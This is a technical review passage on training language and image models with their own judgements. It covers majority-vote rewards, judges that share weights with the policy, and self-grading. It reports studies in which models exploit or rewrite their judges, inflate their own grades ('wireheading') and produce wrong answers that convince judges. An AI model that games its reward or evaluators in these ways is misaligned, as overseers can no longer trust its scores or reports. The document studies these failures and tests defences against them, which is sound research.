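Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of these solutions and scored 0.997. In tests on five models, its update pointed in the same direction as the correct update, within the margin of error. A trained reward model scored slightly lower, at 0.982, because it favoured certain kinds of response on every question. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The researchers estimate that the update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

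The improvement also extended to questions outside the training set. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark. After 20 steps, its majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. The moving judge was an advantage in this experiment. Labels from a frozen copy of the starting model were almost as accurate as current votes, but they produced much less of the useful update.

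The individual steps were good, but the whole run improved the model less than training on correct answers did. Over 20 steps, accuracy on all of MATH-500, measured by a vote among 64 solutions, rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with correct ones. Errors from successive steps also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The runs were very short and used a single model from the Qwen family, which is known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The collapse that Rahman and colleagues saw came hundreds of steps later. The two findings are compatible, because errors that cancel early in training can become aligned as the model changes, and answering 0 to every question is about as strongly shared as an error can be.

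### How early votes settle the outcome

With small groups, luck influences which answer wins the vote. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated how much this matters when two answers start close together. If the model had separate weights for each answer, the chance that the second-placed answer ends up winning would be approximately

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar{\sigma}\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

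Here $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap in log-probability between the two answers, $\eta$ is the size of each training step, $\bar{\sigma}$ measures the noise from the votes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In one simulated example with groups of eight, the second-placed answer won 30% of the time. By this formula, steps a quarter as large would reduce its chance to about 15%. With smaller steps, training averages over more votes, so the answer that starts ahead wins more reliably, whether or not it is right.

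The leading answer usually stopped changing long before either answer was close to certain. The researchers counted a question as decided when one answer reached 95% probability, and none of the 1,792 decided questions they kept training on changed its answer. Accuracy measured late in training may therefore reflect a few noisy early votes.

In a real network, the answers also share weights, so each update to a less popular answer can shift the probabilities of the two leaders by different amounts. The formula above ignores this, and it matched real training only with step sizes 12 to 40 times larger than the actual ones. Hwang and colleagues measured the interactions between answers before training and included them in their predictions. On multiple-choice questions with three models, these predictions were more accurate than a statistical model fitted to the results afterwards. So even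 with one-letter answers, the initial probabilities do not fully determine the winner.

### Preventing collapse

Adding a reward for variety can keep a model from settling on a single answer. Hwang and Hwang studied how large this reward has to be. In their model of a single question, the size of the reward has two thresholds. Below the lower one the policy always collapses, above the upper one it always stays spread over many answers, and between them the outcome depends on the starting policy. The thresholds are 0.1 and about 0.28 when there are ten possible answers, each answer's main reward is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and the variety term pulls the policy toward equal probabilities. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, only changes how quickly the policy collapses.

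A bonus for rare answers has a threshold that we can derive directly. Suppose an answer that appears $N$ times in a group of $G$ receives a bonus of $-b\log(N/G)$ on top of the majority reward. Close to collapse, a typical informative group has $G-1$ copies of the leading answer and one other answer. The other answer scores $b\log G$, and each copy of the leading answer scores $1 + b\log\frac{G}{G-1}$. The difference between them is

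$$b\log(G-1) - 1,$$

so the rare answer gains ground only if $b$ is above $1/\log(G-1)$. For groups of eight, the threshold is 0.51.

This applies if the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Near collapse, the standard deviation is small, so the division magnifies the majority reward. A bonus added after the division isn't magnified, so it has to be two to three times larger.

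Hwang and Hwang tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the eligible problems collapsed onto one answer within 200 steps. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced that share to below 2%. Adding the same bonus after the division had almost no effect, with 62% to 77% collapsing. With the bonus added before the division, the model found a correct answer at least once in 32 attempts on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% without it.

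The bonus preserves correct answers but cannot identify them. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in their single-question model, a term that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so a wrong answer that ranks first will still rank first. Correcting this requires a signal that distinguishes between answers, such as one from a separate verifier.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) changes the source of the labels instead. It describes two versions and a combination of them. In one, the model answers both the original question and a rephrased version, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. An answer that depends on a quirk of the wording then earns less reward. In the other, the labels come from a teacher whose weights are a running average of the policy's past weights. The teacher follows the policy quickly at first and more slowly later, which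 places it between a moving judge and a frozen one.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a public set of mathematics problems and compared the results with ordinary majority voting. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Source of labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Vote on a rephrased question | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
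| Vote by a slowly changing teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |

All the new versions did better than majority voting on the first three benchmarks and slightly worse on AIME, the hardest. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also report more stable training. But neither version rules out collapse in principle. A misconception can persist when a question is rephrased, and a policy that always answers 0 would eventually cause its teacher to do the same.

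Another approach uses the reasoning as well as the final answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that in correct solutions, most intermediate steps already make the solution's own final answer more likely than other candidate answers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this held for an average of 82% of the steps in correct solutions and 24% in incorrect ones. Their method, CoVo, rewards solutions with this pattern. It might catch a model that works out 68.4 grams and then answers 0, because the steps would point to a different answer. The gain over TTRL, which uses majority voting, was small. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% on MATH-500 with CoVo and 67.8% with TTRL. The reward still comes from the model's own probabilities, so a wrong answer would score well if the model's steps consistently favored it.

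### When sharpening helps

If every question ends up with its initial favourite, final accuracy equals the share of questions on which that favourite is correct. Accuracy before training is the average probability of a correct answer. Sharpening therefore helps when

$$\mathbb{P}_x\big[\text{the favourite is correct}\big] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\pi_0(\text{correct answer}\mid x)\big].$$

Suppose a model answers every question correctly 40% of the time. If no single wrong answer to a question appears more than 10% of the time, the correct answer is always the most likely one, and sharpening raises accuracy to 100%. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer to a question the other 60% of the time, sharpening reduces accuracy to zero. The initial accuracy is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to predict the outcome.

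Hwang and Hwang's experiment fits this calculation well. They chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 35.4% to 48.1%, close to the 50% that the formula predicts. The number of problems with a correct majority did not increase, and accuracy rose because the model gave its most common answer more consistently. With the bonus, accuracy on a single attempt was only 36.5%, because the model kept producing other answers.

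Earlier training helps determine which answers a model favours. Of the models that Rahman and colleagues tested with majority-vote rewards, only those specialised in mathematics kept improving. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse even as its reward rose. They then trained its base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by worked solutions to 43,500 problems that included the full reasoning. After this preparation, majority-vote training produced clear gains. It did not when they used the same text but only final solutions. Training on the full reasoning also made the model's own reasoning more likely to support its final answers.

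The choice of questions also matters, because an update on one question can affect answers to others through shared weights. Wilson and colleagues recommend using fresh, varied questions to keep the same errors from accumulating, and labeling them with the current model. They expect majority voting to fail when a misconception affects many questions at once.

Sharpening can also be harmful if a developer has another way to choose between answers. In Hwang and Hwang's experiment, a separate model that scores reasoning steps selected one of 32 solutions to each problem. The selected solution was correct 60.3% of the time when the solutions came from the untrained model, 52.6% after ordinary majority-vote training, and 56.9% after training with the bonus.

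## How updates to the policy alter a judge with shared weights

When a model's own scores rise and outside measures do not, the policy may have exploited an unchanged judge, or training may have changed the judge itself. The meta-rewarding judge came to score the same answers higher, but that training targeted its judging directly. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) trained only the policy in an image generator that scores its own outputs, and measured the two effects separately.

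### The four-way comparison

Their main model, Scale-RAE, joins a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to an image network with 2.4 billion. It first produces a latent, a compressed numerical description of an image, which a decoder can turn into pixels. The language model can take the latent directly as input, so the system can score an image without rendering it.

Chen and Pan used two kinds of score. For the semantic score, the language model takes the latent and the prompt as input, and the score is how strongly it tends to answer "Yes" when asked whether they match. For the denoising score, the system adds noise to the latent and measures how accurately the image network removes it. This score reflects the network's confidence in reconstructing the image and doesn't assess whether the image fits the prompt.

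They tested each score with a shared and a frozen judge. Training left the original weights $\psi_0$ alone and changed only a small set of added weights, an adapter $\phi$. At step $k$, a latent $z$ for prompt $x$ received the score

$$R(z,x;\,\psi_0) \;\text{ from the frozen judge,} \qquad R(z,x;\,\psi_0+\phi_k) \;\text{ from the shared one.}$$

All four policies had trainable adapters of the same size, so the two versions of each score differed only in the weights that produced it. Each version had five runs with different random seeds. Each run lasted 2,000 steps. At each step, the policy generated 12 images for one prompt and learned from their scores through a form of GRPO.

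For outside evidence, Chen and Pan used a panel of three separate models that predict people's image preferences: HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward. They put the three scores on a common scale and averaged them. They also used GenEval and DPG-Bench, two benchmarks of how well images match their prompts. Neither the panel nor the benchmarks influenced training in this part of the work. They looked for runs in which the model's own score rose while the panel's score fell, a severe form of self-approval.

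### Why blocking the gradient does not hold the judge still

If training could adjust the judge's weights to raise the score, the model could get more reward by scoring more generously. To prevent this, Chen and Pan used a stop-gradient, which treats each score as a constant when computing the update, so the update contains no term for how the score depends on the judge's weights.

The judge moves anyway. The update still changes the adapter to make high-scoring images more likely:

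$$\phi_{k+1} = \phi_k + \eta\,\nabla_{\phi}\,\mathcal{J}(\theta_k),$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is the policy's objective, $\theta_k$ stands for all the model's weights and $\eta$ is the step size. The shared judge uses $\phi_{k+1}$ for its next scores, so an image it has already scored may now get a different number. Nothing in the update aims at that change.

Training for self-judging language models usually passes no gradient through the judge, since GRPO receives scores as plain numbers and DPO receives finished labels. Policy updates still change the judge because the two share weights, and separating the roles in the prompt doesn't prevent this. In *SIGMA* (2026), for example, each verdict comes from a separate call, and the judge never sees the reasoning behind the answer. This stops information from leaking between the roles, but the same model fills both.

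A change in the judge's scores is not necessarily harmful, because the judge may rank images as well as before, or better. Chen and Pan therefore assessed damage by the judge's ability to rank rather than by shifts in its scores.

### Exploiting: failure against a fixed objective

| Score | Judge | Change in GenEval (points out of 100) | Variety among images for one prompt (original model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
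| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

The frozen semantic judge could not change, so the policy must have exploited it. In all five runs, the self-score rose and the panel's score fell. The GenEval score fell from 49.5 to about 42, and the DPG-Bench score fell by 3.0 points.

The images still looked normal, and their likelihoods stayed within the original model's typical range, but they strayed from their prompts. In one example, a cat that had faced a window now faced the viewer, and in another, a white truck became a van. Three people compared images for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made them. Excluding ties, they judged the original model's image the better match to the prompt in 67.9% of comparisons and had no clear preference about visual quality.

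The objective was fixed in this failure. The judge would have given any particular image the same score at the first training step and the last, while the policy learned to produce images that scored higher. The objective was a flawed measure of whether an image matches its prompt, and training exposed the flaw.

The denoising runs served as a control. GenEval scores hardly changed with either judge, although the images for each prompt became much more alike. A model can therefore score itself, share weights with its judge and lose variety without the semantic failure. The control is less informative about whether a denoising judge could withstand strong optimisation, because the denoising score rose by only 0.2, compared with 3.79 for the shared semantic judge.

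### Rewriting: a change of the objective

With a shared semantic judge, GenEval fell by 9.4 points. The additional 1.8 points are weak evidence that policy updates rewrote the judge, so Chen and Pan needed to test the judge itself. The policy can exploit a shared judge too, and the benchmark's standard error for the original model was 1.35 points.

Before training, they assembled 300 prompts, each with one latent that satisfied it and one that did not. Every version of the judge scored the same set. The measure was the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which here equals the probability that the judge scores the good latent above the bad one:

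$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr\big[R(z_{\text{good}},x) > R(z_{\text{bad}},x)\big].$$

A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and a judge that guesses has 0.5. The original judge had 0.812. After training with shared weights, the median over the five runs was 0.630, so the judge had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The best run reached only 0.669. The judge with shared weights did worst when the bad latent was a near miss, with an AUC of 0.585. The frozen judge stayed at 0.812 because neither its weights nor the test set had changed.

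Here the objective changed. When the judge reverses its ranking of two images, the next update favours the image that earlier updates would have discouraged. The policy trained toward a series of different scoring functions, and the later ones were less accurate at identifying a good match.

The outcomes also differed between the two judges. Chen and Pan subtracted the change in the panel's score from the change in the self-score, after putting both in standard deviations. The result ranged from 1.93 to 2.99 with the frozen judge and from 4.85 to 6.51 with the shared one. If sharing made no difference, a complete separation in this direction would occur by chance once in 252 times. Some of the larger gap could be a uniform rise in the self-scores, which would not affect what GRPO learns. The AUC and the panel's own score are better evidence of harm, and a separate set of runs reports both:

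| Weights the judge uses | Loss of AUC | Change in panel score |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's current shared weights | 0.18 | −1.19 |
| A running average of those weights | 0.12 | −0.83 |
| The shared weights for 250 steps, then a fixed copy | 0.056 | −0.54 |
| The original weights throughout | 0 | −0.58 |

The more closely the judge followed the policy, the more ranking ability it lost. Sharing weights roughly doubled the fall in the panel's score. Nearly a third of the AUC loss came in the first 250 of 2,000 steps, so policy updates start to alter the judge early. A running average of the policy's weights, which *Co-rewarding* uses for its teacher in work on majority votes, only partly protected the judge's ranking ability.

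### Staleness and self-labelled refreshes

The frozen judge kept its AUC on the stored pairs, but it became worse at ranking the images the policy was now making. Chen and Pan measured the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the panel's on current images, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the policy drifted. Part of the fall may be statistical, because a policy that has learned to score highly produces images that differ less and are harder to rank, but either way the scores provided little useful signal for further training.

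A developer who tested only the stored pairs would have concluded that the frozen judge was as good as ever. If agreement falls in a test on current images, the cause could be a change in the judge, the images, or both. A developer needs both tests to distinguish staleness from rewriting.

The obvious way to fix a stale judge is to update it on new images. Chen and Pan tried this over five rounds of 2,000 steps, with three seeds. Between rounds, they trained the judge on the policy's current images, using its own labels, and then froze it again. Median agreement with the panel recovered to 0.50 after the first refresh but only to 0.19 after the fourth, and it declined again within every round. The judge's own labels familiarise it with the new images but also repeat its mistakes about them.

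*J-Zero* (2026), a method for text models, trains a challenger, a solver and a judge together. The judge learns from preference pairs whose labels must not depend on its own signals, because judge-made labels could reinforce its biases. One type of pair ranks the solver's answer above the challenger's, regardless of the judge's assessment. This keeps the judge from reinforcing its biases only as long as the solver does write the better answers, since the method uses no outside supervision. The anchored co-training methods described earlier instead use corrections from human rankings or unrelated models.

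### Locking the judge and adding a few outside scores

Freezing a copy of the judge prevents rewriting but leaves exploiting untouched, so Chen and Pan combined a locked judge with occasional scores from the panel. In their main setting, the panel scored one image in sixteen:

1. For 250 steps, the judge shares the policy's weights. The system then saves a copy, which serves as the judge from that point on.
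2. The locked judge scores each of the 12 latents at four levels of added noise, from none to 75%, and adds up the results. An image then has to match its prompt in several versions to score well.
3. The live weights, which training continues to change, score the same latents. These scores are not rewards. The system uses them to compute a gap, $h = R_{\text{live}} - R_{\text{locked}}$, for each image.
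4. The system averages $h^2$ over the group and smooths the result over time. When it is in the top quarter of recent values, the system decodes the three images with the largest $h$ and sends them to the panel.
5. The panel's scores replace the self-scores of those three images. A line fitted to past differences between panel scores and self-scores, as a function of $h$, corrects the other nine.

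Using three of the 12 images on about one step in four gives the coverage of one-sixteenth. The rewritten judge thus detects drift, since a large gap means that an image now scores much higher under the live weights than under the saved copy.

| What supplied the reward | Share of images scored externally | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | – | 49.5 | 76.9 |
| Locked judge alone | None | 44.9 | 74.5 |
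| Locked judge with panel scores on a fixed schedule | 1/16 | 54.4 | 78.3 |
| The same, with four noise levels | 1/16 | 58.5 | 80.5 |
| The full method, with the drift trigger and correction | 1/16 | 60.2 | 81.3 |
| The panel | All | 51.5 | 77.8 |
| A separate 7-billion-parameter vision-language model | All | 56.0 | 79.0 |

The full method scored 15.3 GenEval points more than the locked judge alone. The external scores account for 9.5 of those points, the noise levels for 4.1, and the drift trigger and correction for 1.7. The vision-language model in the last row, like the semantic judge, assessed whether an image matches its prompt. The full method beat it with a sixteenth as many external scores, and human raters judged the full method's images the better match in 61.1% of decided comparisons between the two.

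Using the panel for every image gave worse results than using it for one in sixteen. It raised the panel's own score by 1.39, compared with 0.34 under the full method, but improved benchmark results much less. The policy had probably begun to exploit the panel, which is itself a frozen judge. Using the panel less often limits this exploitation.

The warm-up is harder to justify. The panel's score fell almost as much when the judge was locked after 250 steps (−0.54) as when it was frozen from the start (−0.58), and by step 250 the judge had already lost some ranking ability.

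Chen and Pan also tested whether a penalty for moving away from the original model could replace the outside scores. Strengthening the penalty reduced the fall in the panel's score from 1.19 to 0.07, but it also reduced the gain in self-score from 3.89 to 0.69. No run both kept the panel's score within their tolerance and matched the anchored runs' gain in self-score. Since the exploited images are typical of the original model, a penalty on unusual outputs is unlikely to single them out. The test is limited because it measured learning by the self-score, which is the quantity in doubt, and used only the shared judge. A penalty might do better with a locked judge.

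On a second generator, Show-o2, locking the judge alone lowered GenEval from 73.0 to 69.4, while the full method raised it to 79.2. The researchers did not repeat the four-way comparison on Show-o2, so the measured split between exploiting the judge and rewriting it comes from a single model.

### How far the findings carry to text

A policy can clearly exploit a judge's errors even when the two don't share weights. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school mathematics problems against frozen judges with separate weights, so updates to the policy couldn't change the judge. In 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points, while the judges' acceptance of the answers rose in all 11 pairings that recorded it. With the weaker judges, accuracy collapsed, in one pairing from 33% to 9% as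 acceptance rose from 68% to 100%. Judges that started with a higher AUC generally accepted fewer of the wrong answers that training produced. Even the strongest of the main judges accepted a solution that was right until its last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that a model judging its own work learned to exploit the judge. Qwen3-4B wrote answers to similar problems, judged them without a reference solution and trained on the verdicts through DPO. It accepted 72% of its answers before training and 94% after, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou then gave wrong answers from before and after training to a frozen copy of the original judge, which accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the later errors, which changes to the model's own judging cannot explain.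 The setting was unfavourable because the model had to answer without reasoning first. When it could reason, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was around 10 points instead of 74.

Frozen judges go stale less consistently in text. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that outputs the probability that an answer is correct. Its developers adjusted these probabilities using answers from four other models, froze the judge and used it to reward Qwen3-1.7B during training. The probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 7 percentage points on average as the policy's answers changed, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. A frozen judge in Zhu and colleagues' safety experiments also kept its initial level of agreement with GPT-5.

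For rewriting, no published text experiment appears to match the four-way comparison. The closest is in *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026), in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct criticised its own answers, and a fixed judge was compared with one that changed along with the policy. The judge described what an answer lacked, and the answer scored higher the more closely its text resembled that description. Against the original model, the policy trained with the fixed judge won 52.0% of 1,000 comparisons and the one trained with the changing judge won 51.3%, each with a standard error of about 1.6 points. Training with random verdicts gave 49.9%, so training with either judge improved the policy little. Stranges and Yang did not test the judges on a fixed set of answers.

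Zhu and colleagues' comparison of moving and frozen judges does not isolate rewriting either, because their measure of agreement mixes changes in the judge with changes in the answers. *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents for long tasks, sent each training step's judging prompts to the policy's previous checkpoint and compared the replies with GPT-5.4's. The policy applied a given rubric nearly as well as GPT-5.4 but did worse at the judge's two other jobs. However, each checkpoint received different prompts, so these scores also do not show how judging changed over time.

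Many reports on self-judging cannot establish how policy updates alter a judge with shared weights, because they use the term for different arrangements. In *RecurSE* (2026), the model that checks the policy's reasoning is a copy refreshed after every update, so changes to the policy carry over to the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a baseline adapted from self-rewarding, but its judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, so updates cannot change it. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on its own judgements scored 44.5 on a medical benchmark, compared with 43.7 to 45.9 when larger models judged it. All of these judges used ready-made rubrics, and the comparison covers only the final policies.

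Chen and Pan expect policy updates to rewrite the judge wherever they change the weights that produce the score, including in models that generate one token at a time, but they tested only image generators. The mechanism should carry over to text models because it follows from the update rule, but the judge may change in a different direction. In Scale-RAE, learning to make images altered a language model that had to read them, and those two tasks have little in common. Writing and judging text are much more alike, and training on one sometimes improves the other. In both the original self-rewarding experiment and Zhu and colleagues' uncorrupted runs, judges came to agree more with outside verdicts as the policy trained. Rewriting may therefore make a text model's objective better or worse. A developer could check this with little effort by storing a few hundred answer pairs with human rankings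 before training and having every checkpoint judge them.

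## Whether the model learns to approve of itself

A model's scores for its own work can rise because training rewards generous grading, or because the model finds answers that its judge wrongly accepts. Which of these can happen depends on which outputs the training update makes more or less likely.

### Which outputs receive credit

In the most direct arrangement, a model writes an answer, grades it and receives the grade as its reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained models this way with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that makes an output likelier when its reward is above a running average and less likely when it is below. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$, a grade $g$ and a reward $R$, the update is proportional to

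$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(g\mid x,y)\big],$$

where $b$ is the running average and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.

If the grade is the reward, the first term makes highly graded answers more likely, and the second makes high grades more likely. For a given answer, the second term averages to $\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[g\mid x,y]$, the direction that raises the expected grade, so the model learns to give the same answer a higher grade. Without the second term, the update doesn't directly train the model's grading, although grades may still change because answering and grading share weights.

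| Arrangement | Outputs that receive credit | What the credit depends on | Direct pressure on the model's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-grading (Africa and Ting) | The answer and its grade | The grade | Toward the highest grade |
| Self-rewarding (Yuan and colleagues) | The answer | The model's score for the answer | None after the seed training |
| Meta-rewarding (*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*) | Answers and, in the first two rounds, judgements | The judge's scores for answers and the meta-judge's choices between judgements | Toward whatever the meta-judge prefers |
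| DeepSeekMath-V2 | The proof and the model's assessment of it | A separate verifier's score, and how closely the assessment matches it | Toward the verifier's score |

Self-grading creates pressure toward high scores from the first step, whereas in meta-rewarding that pressure developed during training, as the meta-judge came to pick the judgement that gave the higher score almost every time.

### When the grade is the reward

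Africa and Ting call this kind of inflation "wireheading", which means interfering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively.

They prove that wireheading is the best strategy under fairly simple conditions. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and one action, such as awarding oneself full marks, always earns 1. Honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is below 1. Each later reward counts for less by a factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and below 1. Choosing full marks at every step is worth

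$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

and no policy can earn more. Working honestly for one step and acting optimally afterwards is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$, which is positive, so full marks always win.

This comparison doesn't depend on the quality of the answer. Correct answers and nonsense both earn 1 if they get full marks. The result concerns the best possible policy, which training may not reach.

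To see what training does in practice, Africa and Ting used two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. They compared three conditions:

- In the control condition, the model only answered, and an external measure of accuracy supplied the reward.
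- In the ignored-grade condition, the model also graded its answer, but the reward still came from the external measure.
- In the self-grading condition, the model's grade was the reward.

The effect was largest in summarisation. With self-grading, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting define inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarisation, inflation reached about 0.92 with self-grading and 0.55 when the grade was ignored. On film reviews, self-grading produced inflation of only about 0.20. When the grade was ignored, there was almost no inflation on reviews or arithmetic.

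The ignored-grade condition isolates the effect of letting the grade determine the reward. In this condition, the reward for a given answer is the same whatever grade the model writes, so the second term of the update averages to zero, and the inflation of 0.55 can't come from an incentive to grade generously. The model receives the same grading prompt in both conditions, so the extra inflation under self-grading comes from the change of reward.

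However, that change both starts rewarding high grades and stops rewarding accuracy. If accuracy with ignored grades was about 0.20, as in the control condition, the average grade with ignored grades was about 0.75. In that case, self-grading raised grades by roughly 0.20 and lowered accuracy by roughly 0.15. A run with random rewards would have helped show how much of the lost accuracy came just from no longer rewarding it.

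Africa and Ting measured the accuracy of summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary that uses different words can score low, so part of the 0.55 inflation may come from ROUGE rather than overconfidence.

Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so inflated grades can accompany good work as well as bad. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and inflation as two sources of reward that add up, but accuracy contributed nothing to the reward in this condition. More likely, the model could already do much of the arithmetic, and nothing in the reward pushed it to stop answering correctly.

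### When only the answers receive credit

In Zhou's self-play experiments, DPO trained the model on its answers but not on the verdicts that sorted them into pairs. The main task was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and the short answer format left little room for reasoning.

Qwen3-4B's acceptance rate ended 74 percentage points above its accuracy. About 51 points of that gap existed before training because the judge was already lenient, and self-play added the other 23. In a longer run of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy did not clearly improve.

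The size of the gap depends on accuracy. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The acceptance rate is $a(1-m) + (1-a)f$, and subtracting the accuracy $a$ gives

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - am \;\le\; 1-a.$$

This bound holds for any judge, because no acceptance rate can exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The version that uses accuracy from before training could fail only if training made the model less accurate. How close the gap comes to its limit is more informative than whether the bound holds.

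| Model and setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after training (points) | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, short answers | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, short answers | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 | not reported |

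On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct. This gap can be small even when the judge is bad at catching errors. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B still accepted more than half of its wrong answers after training, and the gap was small mainly because the model made few mistakes. The same model could therefore show a much larger gap on problems it usually gets wrong.

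A control experiment ruled out DPO itself as the cause. Zhou kept the algorithm and the data but rewarded answers that matched the known solution. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one point. When the judge supplied the reward instead, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy did not change.

The new errors also convinced judges that had not taken part in training:

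| Judge | Wrong answers accepted after the first round | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three agreeing | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The other judges accepted wrong answers more often than we would expect if self-play had only taught the model to satisfy its own unusual preferences. The increase was smallest for Llama, so some of the effect may be specific to Qwen and Gemma. The later wrong answers were shorter on average and looked tidy, but contained arithmetic mistakes.

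Zhou then trained the policy against the three-judge panel, accepting an answer only if all three agreed. The policy learned to satisfy all three, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Adding judges doesn't help much if they all respond to the same signs of plausibility.

### A judge that answers first

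After self-play, a judge instructed to recompute the solution and reject doubtful answers still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on a set of 128 problems. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. False acceptances fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer.

If a judge works out its own answer independently and accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't be higher than its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. The actual false acceptance rate was 71.9%, so the judge was not checking independently, despite instructions to do so. Zhou attributes this to anchoring, where seeing the proposed answer influences the judge's own calculation.

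The remedy also prevented self-approval when used as a training reward. Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accept that answer only if it matched the judge's own. Across three runs and two rounds, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. The model's accuracy at mathematics barely changed.

These experiments gave the judge a large advantage. The same model solved 93% of the problems as the judge but about 20% in the short format required of the policy. In an ordinary self-rewarding loop, the policy can reason too, and the two roles are more likely to make the same mistakes.

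A weak judge may not benefit from writing its own solution first. On programming problems, Zhou let the judge select from 16 candidate programs and compared its acceptance rate with the share that passed hidden tests. Having an 8-billion-parameter judge write its own solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. Open-ended writing is harder still because it has no single answer for the judge to commit to.

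### Do judges favour their own work?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good answers from other models. In a self-rewarding loop, all the candidates come from the same model, so self-preference has no effect on training if it raises all their scores equally. It matters when the candidates come from different models, or when some of the model's answers look more typical of it than others.

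Self-preference is also hard to measure. A judge may choose its own answer because the answer is better, or because the judge can't tell which of two answers is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) introduced a control for the second possibility in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and replaced the judge's answer with a similarly bad one from another model. They counted as self-preference only the extra votes the judge gave its own answer compared with the replacement.

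Across four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, but only 0.3 points more often than for other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time, and 19.3 points of that remained after the control. The remainder tended to be greater in larger models.

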